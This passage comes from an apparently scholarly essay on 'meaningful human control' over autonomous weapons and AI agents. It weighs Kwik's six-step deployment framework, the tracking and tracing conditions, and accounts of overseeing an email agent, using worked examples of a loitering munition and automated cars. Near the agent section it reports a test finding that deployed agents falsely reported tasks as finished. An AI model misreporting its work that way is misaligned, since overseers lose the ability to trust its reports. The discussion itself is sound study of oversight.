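| 1 | Awareness | Technical: knows what the weapon can and can't do, and how reliable it is. Contextual: knows what is in the area. Interaction: knows how the weapon will react to those surroundings, including enemy countermeasures. |
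| 2 | Weaponeering | Chooses a weapon for the target, or decides against using the autonomous one. |
| 3 | Context control | System control: restricts tasks, targets and munitions, and decides whether the weapon may go on learning. Operational control: limits the area and time, or changes the surroundings, for example by closing a road. Linked control: keeps a live connection through which a person can supervise and intervene. |
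| 4 | Predictability | Can foresee the likely effects. |
| 5 | Accountability | Can fairly be held responsible if the attack breaks the law. |
| 6 | Assessment awareness | Finds out what happened and uses it in the next cycle. |

The last row is formally a fourth kind of awareness, which Kwik moves to the end because it comes after the attack. The main processes run from the top of the table to the bottom. Technical awareness makes interaction awareness possible, since nobody can tell how a weapon will react to its surroundings without knowing the weapon. Awareness as a whole informs weaponeering and context control. Awareness and context control together make prediction possible. All four of these facets contribute to accountability. Kwik holds that a deployer must fulfil the facets in sequence.

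The framework covers only the operational phase. Kwik accepts that people also exercise judgement when they design, test and buy a weapon, but the framework accounts for those decisions only through what the deployer knows about the resulting weapon. If the design doesn't allow the deployer to set a limit that lawful use requires, the deployer should discover this at step 1 and reject the weapon at step 2.

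Kwik's doctoral thesis, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024), develops the same approach further for practical use and includes flowcharts for commanders. Kwik expected the framework to outlast the phrase "meaningful human control" because it rests on law and targeting practice, not that wording. According to *Meaningful Human Command*, the UN expert group has since adopted a different term, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

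### One deployment through the six steps

Suppose an enemy unit fires rockets from a farming valley and moves its launchers within four minutes of each salvo. A brigade commander is considering a loitering munition, a small drone that searches an area by itself and dives onto anything its software classifies as a launcher.

At step 1, the commander reads in the test report that the software mistakes one farm vehicle in 200 for a launcher. Surveillance shows about forty farm vehicles at work in the valley by day and no more than two at night. An intelligence officer adds that the enemy covers its launchers with netting and puts out decoys, so the munition will miss some launchers and attack decoys.

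These facts already allow a rough forecast. If the munition flies by day and inspects each of the forty vehicles once, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent.

At step 2, the commander compares weapons. Artillery would arrive after the launchers had left. Sending the munition over the whole valley in daylight would put farmers at more risk than the commander will accept. If that were the only way to use it, the commander would refuse and the process would end here. The commander keeps it as an option because its use can be restricted.

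At step 3, the commander limits the targets to launchers, switches off the munition's in-flight learning and forbids attacks within 300 metres of a building. The munition may search only the northern half of the valley, between 2:00 and 2:30 a.m., while military police keep the access road closed. An operator watches the video feed and can abort an attack, although hills will block the signal for part of the flight.

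At step 4, the commander can make a forecast good enough to act on. With at most two farm vehicles in the area, the chance of attacking one is about 1 per cent even if the operator never intervenes. The munition will probably hit a launcher or a decoy, or find nothing.

If it hits a farmer after all, step 5 is an inquiry into what the commander knew and decided. In step 6, the next morning, analysts study the recording and find that the software nearly classified a crop sprayer, with its long folding booms, as a launcher. They add this to the information the next deployer will read.

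Now suppose one of the earlier steps had a gap. If the testers never tried the software on crop sprayers, the true error rate for those vehicles might be one in ten. If both vehicles out that night are sprayers, the chance of attacking at least one is then 19 per cent. If instead the surveillance is a week old and the harvest has since begun, there may be thirty vehicles working under floodlights, which makes the chance 14 per cent. If the commander sets no end time and nobody limits the area, the munition could still be circling over the whole valley when all forty vehicles come out in the morning, and the chance is back to 18 per cent.

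Kwik's processes lead from both awareness and context control to predictability, but a gap in awareness is more dangerous than the missing limits in one respect, because it can leave the deployer with a confident forecast that is false. The commander who forgot the limits can discover the problem by redoing the forecast. If the commander instead relies on a misleading test report or old surveillance, the calculation still gives 1 per cent, and nothing in it shows that the figure is wrong.

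The example also shows that forecasting begins well before step 4. At step 2, Kwik has the deployer reject a weapon that can't meet the requirements of humanitarian law, and nobody can judge that without predicting what the weapon would do. At step 3, the commander chose the night flight because the forecast for daytime was bad. Kwik's process is a cycle that repeats from one operation to the next, but this commander went back and forth between forecasts and limits within a single operation. The strict sequence therefore oversimplifies the process, but the back and forth supports the idea that predictability is a goal, since the commander kept adding limits until the forecast was acceptable.

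### Tighter limits in place of understanding

Kwik claims that a deployer can compensate for deficiencies in awareness "by greatly intensifying" context control. The claim rests on the example of a commander who finds a weapon's AI too advanced or opaque to understand and so is inclined to restrict its use. The example shows how a cautious commander would respond, but not whether the restrictions make up for the lack of understanding. The valley helps to answer that question.

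The chance of attacking a farm vehicle depends on the error rate, which the commander knows from technical awareness, and on the number of vehicles, which context control can reduce. If there are no farm vehicles in the area, the chance is zero whatever the error rate. If there is one, the chance equals the error rate, which could be anything if the commander knows nothing about the software. Such a commander has to set limits that exclude nearly all farm vehicles. A commander who at least knows that the error rate is below one in ten can allow a vehicle or two and still cap the risk.

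The compensation works only for some kinds of awareness. Tighter limits make contextual awareness more important, because the commander needs good surveillance to be sure that the area is empty. Physical limits, like those on the drone over the open sea, are also safer than limits that rely on the software, such as the rule about buildings.

Kwik's claim about compensation seems to conflict with an earlier article. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) argued that if a lack of transparency leaves the deployer with too little technical awareness, this alone rules out any use that complies with humanitarian law. Kwik repeats that argument in the 2022 article, a few pages before the claim about compensation. If a lack of transparency alone can make every use unlawful, controlling the context cannot make any use lawful.

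The two positions are compatible if deployers must have a minimum of technical awareness to use the weapon at all, and tighter limits can make up for what they don't know beyond that. Requiring a minimum would be reasonable, because a deployer needs some understanding of a weapon to judge which limits will be effective. But Kwik doesn't say where the minimum lies, and ends the article by asking how much transparency states should design into their systems. Until someone answers that question, a commander can't tell whether to use a particular opaque weapon under tighter limits or refuse to use it.

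Kwik quotes van den Boogaard and Roorda for a stronger version, in which a full capacity to decide on a weapon's use may "fully" compensate for not understanding its possible effects. This is convincing if the commander decides against the weapon, since an unused weapon has no effects to predict, but a commander who uses it can't predict its effects any better for having been free to refuse.

### A core element that is not quite a facet

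The abstract of Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists five core elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. In the article itself, Kwik calls the fourth predictability and includes it among the five "major facets", but then agrees with Musco Eklund that it is a goal-element. Kwik later calls it a "goal-facet" whose fulfilment depends on awareness and context control, and treats accountability similarly. Deployers therefore cannot directly carry out two of the five core elements, although Kwik defines a facet as something that decision-makers must implement.

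"Goal-facet" fairly describes predictability's place in Kwik's diagram. Kwik also uses "facet" more loosely, for any node that the processes connect, and a node can result from some facets and cause others. The term doesn't settle what the deployer has to do at step 4. If predictability is simply a function of awareness and context control, the deployer has nothing to do at that step, because completing the earlier steps already provides predictability.

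Kwik's heading for this process suggests a different answer, because in it awareness and context control "permit" prediction, which implies that someone still has to predict. The commander in the valley had the error rate, the number of vehicles and the hours of the flight, but also had to combine them and ask whether the result was acceptable. A tired staff could collect the same facts and launch without combining them or asking that question.

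The abstract's word, "prediction", is therefore better. Prediction is something a deployer can do or neglect, so it meets Kwik's definition of a facet. Awareness and context control help to produce predictability, the condition that makes prediction possible. If Kwik had treated predictability as a goal and prediction as a separate duty, there would be no need for a hybrid term.

Kwik also narrows the goal view. Musco Eklund suggested that the other elements in general serve predictability, but in Kwik's framework only awareness and context control lead to it. Kwik describes no process from weaponeering to predictability, which is odd, since replacing a loitering munition with a simpler weapon may make the outcome easier to predict than any limit on the munition's use would. Predictability is itself a means to accountability, which Kwik calls the end result of the whole scheme.

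### What the peer reviewers thought

The journal *Laws* published two reviews of the first version of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. The first reviewer called the article excellent and described its claim that predictability and accountability are goals, not facets, as "an important proposition". The second reviewer said it summarized other people's proposals, had no thesis in its introduction, and was novel only in its synthesis. This reviewer also found the main diagram messy and said it complicated the problem instead of helping readers understand it.

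The second reviewer is largely right about novelty. The idea that predictability is the goal came from Musco Eklund, as Kwik acknowledges, and Kwik cites earlier writers in support of the processes that lead to it. But unlike a list of elements, the synthesis lets an investigator trace a bad forecast in the valley to the test report, the surveillance or the missing limits, each of which calls for a different remedy.

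The published introduction sets out hypotheses and a main contribution, perhaps in response to this criticism. It names the framework as the contribution and doesn't mention the claim that predictability is the goal. The published text is also less definite than the first reviewer's summary, because it still lists predictability as one of the facets.

That reviewer's only criticism was that Kwik's discussion of awareness might underestimate the "black box" character of AI. The problem also affects the proposition the reviewer admired. If deployers can't understand the software, they lose one of the framework's two sources of predictability and must rely much more on context control.

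### What a survey of opinions can show

Musco Eklund and Kwik both collected what people had written about control and sorted it into themes. This is a good way to learn what states and campaigners are asking for, but a much weaker way to learn how the elements are related, because a claim about cause and effect can be widely repeated and still be false.

When every statement gets equal weight, organisations that publish more statements have more influence on the result. Kwik's bibliography has 106 entries, of which nine are by the ICRC and six by Article 36 or its managing partner. Not every entry supplied data for the framework, but one organisation restating its view each year can look like growing agreement. The match between Kwik and Musco Eklund isn't independent confirmation either, because Kwik began by sorting the material into Musco Eklund's categories.

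The rule for including texts causes a bigger problem for the goal claim. A text qualified whether it described a condition as necessary for control or only as contributing to it. Those are different relations, since only a condition that merely contributes can have a substitute. The method puts both descriptions in the same category, so it can't be used to determine which is right. Some of the phrases Kwik used to find processes have a similar weakness. "Is linked to" doesn't indicate which of two facets affects the other, or whether something else affects both.

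Kwik also deliberately looked for common ground. The lawyer Thilo Marauhn's account, one of those in the article's opening demonstration, reduces control to knowledge and intention and does not include accountability, but Kwik sets that difference aside. This works well enough when a writer has merely left something out, but not when writers contradict each other, as they do over whether linked control is always required. In that case, Kwik includes linked control with a warning that opinions differ.

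The framework depends less on this survey than its method section suggests. Kwik says that sources rarely mention assessment awareness and adds it by logical inference, because any good decision process reviews its results. The claim that predictability is the goal is also supported mostly by argument. For example, one writer Kwik cites reasons that the longer a weapon is active, the more likely unforeseen factors are to enter its surroundings. The strength of that reasoning doesn't depend on how many sources give it.

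The links are causal in different senses. Interaction awareness means knowing how a weapon will respond to the situations it may encounter. A commander who knows this, and also knows which situations are coming, can already mostly predict what the weapon will do. The link from awareness to predictability is therefore partly a matter of definition, so it is unsurprising that agreement on it is widespread. The link from context control is different because a shorter flight changes what the munition encounters as well as what the commander knows.

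The same opinions also fit a different structure. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) treats meaningful human control as a weighted score with five parts, in which prediction is separate from understanding. The illustrative weights are 0.25 for how well a state understands the system, 0.25 for how well it can predict the system's actions, 0.30 for the ability to override them, 0.10 for time to intervene and 0.10 for the ability to audit decisions afterwards.

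Suppose that each part runs from 0 to 1, and that better documentation raises a state's understanding from 0.4 to 0.8, which adds 0.1 to the total. If the improved understanding also raises prediction from 0.4 to 0.8, as Kwik would expect, the total rises by another 0.1, and the state gets credit twice for the same documentation. A sum also lets high scores on some parts make up for a low score on another, so a state that cannot predict the system at all could score 0.75 with perfect scores on everything else. On Kwik's view that combination makes little sense, because perfect understanding would bring some ability to predict.

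*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* supports its choice of parts with a study by Verdiesen and Dignum, in which panels from the military, foreign policy, NGOs and industry deliberated about values. The panels most consistently selected human oversight, predictability and accountability. But the paper acknowledges that this shows only how salient the values are, and reports finding no published study of how much weight each part should carry.

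The panels' choices fit Kwik's chain and the weighted sum equally well, since people can care about predictability whether it is a component of control or a result of other things. To help separate the two accounts, researchers could give two groups of officers the same munition and the same valley, show the full test report to only one group, and compare both groups' forecasts with what the munition does.

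## The view that control consists of tracking and tracing

Article 36, the ICRC and Kwik built their accounts mainly from what armies do, or should do, with weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the broader philosophical question of what makes a person responsible for an ordinary action. They extended an existing answer to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

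Predictability is not one of the two conditions, tracking and tracing. But these are presented as necessary, with no claim that together they are sufficient, so someone could add predictability as a third condition without contradicting the view. One of the two may also already require some predictability under another name.

### Guidance control

The tracking and tracing view draws on a theory of responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain those actions. Compatibilism suits a theory about machines because it doesn't make responsibility depend on a special human power to escape causation. If responsibility did depend on such a power, handing a decision to a machine might automatically destroy responsibility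 for it.

In this theory, people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. That depends on the mechanism that led to the action, such as deliberation or a craving. The mechanism has to respond to reasons and be the person's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, when there is a strong reason to act differently, it usually leads the person to recognise the reason and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger collapse in the street, know that they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. Their fear doesn't respond to the reason, so they aren't responsible for staying inside. A mechanism need only respond to enough reasons across a broad enough range of circumstances.

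A mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which means they believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame them for the effects. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons belong to whoever brainwashed them. By contrast, someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random method, and has to accept that others will hold them to account for the result.

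Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to machines by treating them as part of the mechanism through which people act. The two requirements then apply to the whole arrangement, which includes the device, its users and designers, its surroundings and the rules people follow.

### How each half becomes a design condition

The requirement to respond to reasons is called tracking. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A thermometer tracks a room's temperature in this sense because its reading would have been lower if the room had been colder.

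Suppose a weapon has a sensor that checks for children near a target. The sensor tracks the presence of children if two statements are true:

- If children were present, the sensor would report them.
- If no children were present, the sensor would not report any.

Both statements cover situations that may never arise, so a good record isn't enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. The classifier was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They don't rule out machine learning or probabilistic systems, but they accept that people may need to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

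The system must also track reasons, which means its behaviour would have to change if the relevant people had different moral reasons. The machine doesn't need to understand those reasons, and they can belong to a designer, a legislator or anyone else in the chain, not only the person using it.

The tracing condition adapts the requirement that a mechanism be one's own. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for cases such as the drunk driver, who may be in no state to make decisions at the time of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases involving several people and a machine. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

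The example of an airline pilot shows how responsibility can move along the chain. In an emergency, pilots normally defer to the systems that steer modern aircraft away from a collision. A pilot who neglects to check beforehand whether the system will let them do their duty may be responsible if it later prevents them. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of these people failed to do their part, responsibility may trace back to that person instead.

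### An automated car that meets one condition and fails the other

Suppose a company makes a car that drives itself in towns. It stops at red lights and keeps its distance from other vehicles, but it often fails to detect cyclists.

Maria tested the software, so she knows about this weakness. She sends the car out with no one inside, along a street full of cyclists, and it hits one. The car meets the tracing condition, because Maria understood what it could do and knew she would rightly be blamed for any harm. But it fails the tracking condition, because the cyclist's presence was a strong reason to brake and the car drove just as it would have on an empty road.

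The city could solve this problem without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles, which would keep cyclists away from cars that can't deal with them safely. Changing the surroundings can therefore improve tracking, and Kwik would call this context control.

The company's next model detects cyclists reliably except when the sun is low and the road is wet. The engineers know this, but they consider the owner responsible for the car because the sales contract says so. Tom, who buys one, accepts responsibility but believes that the car detects cyclists in any weather. If low sun and wet roads coincide rarely enough for the car to reach the reliability threshold, it meets the tracking condition. It fails the tracing condition because no one both understands the weakness and accepts responsibility for the car. Santoni de Sio and van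 den Hoven describe knowledge and responsibility being split in the same way between programmers and commanders, and conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap.

A better sensor would remove this weakness, but the same gap could arise with the next weakness. The company could satisfy the tracing condition by training owners before they drive the car, or by accepting responsibility itself.

Maria's case also shows a difficulty with tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the law. They say this meets the tracking condition because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same logic, if Maria hadn't cared about cyclists, her car would have met the condition while driving exactly the same way.

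They say an automated car should follow the traffic rules set by the public authority, and perhaps not a driver's own interpretation of them. But it's not clear why the laws of war don't take priority over the commander's reasons in the same way. They acknowledge that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question that their definition doesn't settle. Two people could therefore agree on everything a car does and still disagree about whether it meets the tracking condition.

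### Near and distant reasons

Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio made this question more manageable by arranging reasons on a scale from "proximal" to "distal". Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that proximal reasons are close in time to an action and narrow in scope, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and further removed from the action. They include values, social norms and plans, such as the plan to get home safely.

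A car can respond perfectly to a driver's near reasons and still fail to respond to distant ones. Suppose a driver has switched on the autopilot and fallen asleep. The car would stop at once if the driver pressed the brake, but it keeps driving towards an obstacle that its sensors have missed. A car that detected the sleeping driver and pulled over would be more automated, and it would also respond better to the driver's plan to get home alive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control.

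They also sketch a rule for conflicts between reasons, under which the car follows a near reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. In one of their invented cases, John is going home late on autopilot when his car reaches the scene of an accident. He doesn't want to stop, so he takes the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help. Society's duty to rescue people is the more distant reason here, and it takes priority over John's wishes.

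They don't insist that cars should do this, and other rules could give the driver more say. But the case shows how far tracking can depart from the ordinary idea of control. John has lost control of his car in the everyday sense, yet by their criterion it is under meaningful human control because it responds to legislators' reasons.

### Reasons people have and reasons they think they have

Veluwenkamp found an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida thinks it is going to rain and wants to stay dry, she has a motivating reason to take an umbrella. But if it isn't going to rain, she may have no normative reason to take one.

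Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons as intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons or something close to them. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory only works with normative reasons. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe that taking it will satisfy the craving, but they can't respond to the facts that count against taking it. A system that merely followed its user's intentions could have the same defect.

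This correction creates another problem. Some writers use tracking to work out who is responsible. On their view, if the car responds to the driver's reasons, the driver is responsible for what it does. But according to many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons are the same for everyone. If the driver has a reason to want the car to brake because braking would save a life, the engineer and the regulator have the same reason. We therefore can't work out which of them is responsible from knowing that the car responded to that reason.

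Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Supporters of the account could reject those moral theories, but that would be a lot to give up for a theory of machine control. They could go back to motivating reasons, but then they could no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza for support. Or they could use tracing instead of tracking to identify who is responsible, which is the option Veluwenkamp prefers.

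Baum and colleagues propose another solution, in which a person's role determines which reasons a system should respond to on that person's behalf. For example, a professor has a reason to protect time for students because she supervises them, while a journalist who emails her has no such reason. This ties the reasons to a particular person even if the moral principle behind them applies to everyone.

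Their solution works best when one person with a clear role sets up the system, and they limit their account to such cases. It helps less with a car, where the driver, manufacturer and road authority all have roles that give them a reason to prevent collisions. Veluwenkamp's option is simpler there, because the tracing condition already requires at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

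### From conditions to engineering

An engineer who reads that a car must respond to relevant moral reasons still doesn't know what to build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to solve this problem by deriving four properties from the tracking and tracing conditions, using automated cars and AI-based hiring as examples. The group is from Delft University of Technology, and its fields include engineering, philosophy and design.

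- The system has an explicit moral domain and stays within it. Car engineers already specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car can operate. This property adds the situations in which it ought, or ought not, to operate.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, their surroundings and each other's limits. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as being in charge, nobody is steering.
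- People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires. A driver whom the car alerts at the very last second has the authority to take over but not the ability.
- Records connect what the AI does to the human decisions behind it, and the people who make those decisions know that they are responsible for them.

The group considers all four properties necessary for meaningful human control but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and a system falls outside such control if it lacks any one of them entirely. They admit that requiring explicit records is stricter than the original tracing condition, but argue that without such records nobody could check whether tracing holds.

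Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, aims for a framework that would work in any field. The framework divides a system into its parts and orders the people who influence the system by how close they are to the technology, from the driver to regulators and society at large. Calvert thinks Kwik's framework focuses too much on the operator and leaves out the people further from the technology.

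Calvert also describes a 2024 attempt to quantify tracing for automated cars. The method identifies the parts of the driving system, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic around them. It then assesses how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, and produces a score. Because the score measures tracing, Maria's car might score high without responding properly to cyclists.

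### An AI agent that nobody watches step by step

Most of these refinements assume that someone could, in principle, watch the system and step in. Baum and colleagues consider a case where that would defeat the system's purpose. An AI agent handles email for a professor who leads a research group, sorting messages, drafting replies and declining meetings at a rate of dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each action, she might as well do the work herself.

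If she reviews the results only occasionally, she may notice a problem too late. Over a week, the agent might decline several meetings for reasons such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students. She would object to this pattern, although no single refusal looks wrong. The agent responds to a near reason, the clash in her diary, but not to a distant one, her commitment to her students.

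Baum and colleagues propose that a person exercise most of her control over an agent before it starts. She writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She might discover, for example, that she never wrote down that students come first. The agent must be able to accept reasons that have exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. It must also keep records that she can compare with the agenda, and her revisions must reach it promptly.

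The paper's treatment of responsibility bears most directly on predictability. If the professor's agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, Baum and colleagues ask whether her agenda was adequate to her role, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks demanded. They don't ask whether she foresaw or controlled that particular message. She gave up that kind of control when she delegated the work, so a theory that required it would leave a responsibility gap every time something like this happened.

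She is "answerable" for the message even if she did everything right, meaning the people affected can demand an explanation from her. If she has a good justification or excuse, nobody should blame her. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for harm they had no chance to foresee, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that they could have responded earlier, by taking precautions against that type of harm.

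This reply is convincing, but it establishes only that someone owes the victim an explanation, which is less than the phrase "closing the responsibility gap" suggests. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation, and if the professor has a good excuse, there may be nobody to blame. Someone who thinks a responsibility gap means that nobody is to blame would say the gap is still there.

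The account also requires agents to follow their agendas, which current agents may not do. Baum and colleagues cite a test by Shapira and others that found eleven kinds of failure in deployed agents, including reporting tasks as finished when they were not. They conclude that if people can't yet build agents that meet the requirements, they should delay high-risk uses rather than relax them.

### Predictability through tracking

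Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define tracking without reference to predictability, but it is easy to infer predictability from tracking. If a car brakes whenever a cyclist is in its path, someone who knows this and can see a cyclist ahead can predict that the car will brake. The more consistently a system responds to reasons, the more its behaviour follows from things that people can know.

The wording of the tracking condition implies that verified tracking includes predictability in roughly the narrow sense of knowing how the system responds to a given situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. To verify this, testers have to establish what the system would do in situations that haven't happened yet, such as meeting a husky in the snow, which amounts to predicting its responses. If a car braked for every cyclist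 but its engineers had no grounds for expecting it to do so, it would respond to reasons but still fail this part of the condition.

This matters for systems that continue to learn. Calvert suggests that an AI-driven car can be assumed to learn from experience and so adhere better to human reasons. But the ICRC's objection to weapons that learn after testing applies here too, because even if the car improves, nobody can demonstrate this without checking the new version. A manufacturer could meet the verification requirement by collecting what its cars have learned and testing each update before releasing it.

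Tracking doesn't guarantee predictability in the broad sense, which covers what will actually happen. A car that swerves around a hole its passenger can't see has responded to a good reason, but it still surprises the passenger. John's car also surprises him, because it follows the law on rescue when he expects it to respond to his foot on the pedal. He could have predicted this if he had known the rule, but the more distant the reasons a system responds to, the more its user has to know about other people's reasons.

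Veluwenkamp's distinction between motivating and normative reasons has a similar effect on predictability. An assistant that responds to Alida's motivating reasons will pack her umbrella whenever she believes it will rain, so she can predict its behavior from her own beliefs. An assistant that responds to normative reasons will leave the umbrella at home if rain is no longer forecast. This serves her better, but she can't predict it unless she has seen the new forecast too.

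Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the reasons in a case, weighed against each other, may not favour any one action, and that this makes both tracking and tracing harder to achieve. Suppose an automated taxi can take a quick route past a school or a slow one through quiet streets, and the reasons on each side don't settle which is better. A passenger who knew every relevant reason still couldn't tell which route it would take. If the designers programmed it always to take the slow route in such cases, the taxi would be more predictable but no more responsive to reasons, so predictability can't be the same thing as tracking.

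Predictability does not ensure tracking either. Someone who knows that the classifier detects snow rather than features of the animal can predict how it will label a husky in a snowy field.

### Predictability through tracing

The tracing condition leads more directly to predictability, because it requires somebody to understand what the system can do and what effects it could have. A person probably cannot understand a car's capabilities without being able to predict some of its behaviour.

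Predictability can support either tracking or tracing, as two of the later accounts show. Both draw on co-active design, a method for teams of people and machines in which each member has to be predictable to the others. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use it for their second property, compatible pictures of the task, which they say help a system respond to human reasons, as tracking requires. In Calvert's account, a set of principles that draws on the same method mainly supports tracing, because it helps ensure that a responsible person has the knowledge and ability to act. They may both be right. A driver who can predict what the car will do knows when to take over, which makes the driver and car together more responsive to reasons and makes it fairer to hold the driver responsible.

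Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also say that nobody can predict precisely how people and AI will behave together over time, because the AI learns and its environment keeps changing. They don't conclude that such systems are beyond control. Cooperation can still require predictability, as long as the predictability it requires is limited. For example, a driver needs to know whether the car will brake for the lorry ahead, but doesn't need to know where the car will be next week.

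The amount of prediction that tracing requires depends on what "understand" means. Kozlovski points out that the word could mean knowing how a system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic, and that the account deliberately leaves this vague to fit different systems. On the first reading, tracing requires some prediction. On the second it might not, since an engineer could know how a learning algorithm works but have little idea what it will do after a month of training on new data.

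The condition concerns possible effects, which is a weak requirement if taken literally. Someone who tosses a coin knows that it will land heads or tails and takes responsibility for either. Similarly, a manager whose delivery robot chooses at random among ten tested routes doesn't know which one it will take, but understands what could happen on all of them. This seems to be enough for tracing. But someone who gives an AI agent full access to their email and bank account may also understand that it could send any message to anyone, or spend all their money. They would be right about its possible effects and still have almost no idea what to expect.

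Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a reason to ask for more than this when they say that tracing ensures there are people who can and will act to prevent an accident, as well as someone to blame after one. A person who has no reason to expect an outcome can do little to prevent it, except refuse to use the system or restrict everything it can do. The same is true of the precautions on which Baum and colleagues base responsibility. The professor has no reason to write a rule against leaking confidential work unless she can foresee that her agent might do it, though she doesn't have to foresee which manuscript it will send to the wrong person.

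## What has to be predictable, to whom and how closely

People who disagree about whether control requires predictability often mean different things by "predictability". If a commander launches a loitering munition to attack radar trucks, someone might try to predict how its software will label a particular vehicle, when and where it will dive, or whom the explosion will hurt. They could predict any one of these and have little idea of the others.

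### Outputs, actions and effects

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR by Holland Michel (2020), defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's "outputs or effects". *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) adopts this definition and the study's distinction between technical and operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs a task as accurately as it did in testing or earlier use, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions.

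The label that the munition's software gives a vehicle is an output, and it is easy to predict if the software labels the same image a radar truck every time. The dive is an action, and it also depends on which vehicles drive past. The effects depend on the warhead too. Article 36 points out that a large blast with flying fragments differs from a charge that applies its force narrowly. Two munitions with identical software could strike the same truck at the same moment, and only the one with the larger blast might kill the family in the house beside it.

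Technical predictability concerns a rate, so a system can have it even when people can predict little about particular cases. For example, a classifier may be right 95 per cent of the time in the field, as it was in testing, even though nobody can tell which of the next hundred vehicles it will misclassify. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence (2023)* argues that an average is no longer enough for many AI systems, and that people need predictions for the particular question, order or conditions.

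One of its examples has an average success rate of 62.5 per cent over a set of journeys. That figure could describe a delivery robot that always arrives in dry weather and never in rain, if five days out of eight are dry, or one that fails at random on three days out of eight. The first robot's owner can avoid losing any parcels by keeping it indoors when it rains, but the owner of the second can only decide whether to accept the losses.

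Some disagreements disappear once it is clear what people are trying to predict. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on military ethics, holds that a system must be predictable to count as reliable, because nobody can rely on a system without knowing what it will do. A landmine can be reliable in this sense even though nobody can foresee who its victims will be, because the article's claim requires only that the mine's response to weight be predictable.

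### The weapon in its surroundings

Richard Moyes wrote in Article 36's 2016 briefing that predictability is partly a characteristic of the technology, but "more fundamentally" of the interaction between the technology and the place where it operates. Anti-radiation missiles, which attack radar stations and jammers, illustrate this. According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, they generally lock onto the strongest radio source within their search cone and can't tell a civilian source from a military one.

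A commander can predict fairly well what such a missile will hit over a front line where only military radars are transmitting. Near an airport, the same missile may destroy the radar that guides airliners. The article says that missiles used this way "predictably misbehave", and blames the people who fired them there. The blame is fair if those people knew, or should have known, about the airport. If they had no way of knowing, they could not have predicted the strike, even though the missile's response to radar was predictable.

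Testers therefore can't sum up a weapon's predictability in a single figure. The same article makes this point about reliability, with the example of a rifle that jams more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and most often in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a weapon unreliable within an hour. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) likewise concludes from the institute's research that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable.

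Bode and Watts list three things that affect predictability: the complexity of the task, that of the environment, and the number of systems that interact. The last is easy to overlook because testers may have tried each system separately. If one heat-seeking munition sets a truck on fire, for example, the heat may attract the next one.

### Whose forecast counts

Predictability depends on who is predicting. A dog's owner may know exactly what it will do when the doorbell rings, while a visitor has no idea. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes this point with a similar example. An engineer can often say precisely what a complicated machine will do in conditions where a layperson could only guess.

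A weapon's designers can predict how it will respond to many kinds of object and weather, but they don't know where an army will use it. Whoever deploys it knows the place and time. An operator watching a live video feed has the most recent information and needs to predict only a few seconds ahead, but by then may only be able to choose whether to stop the strike.

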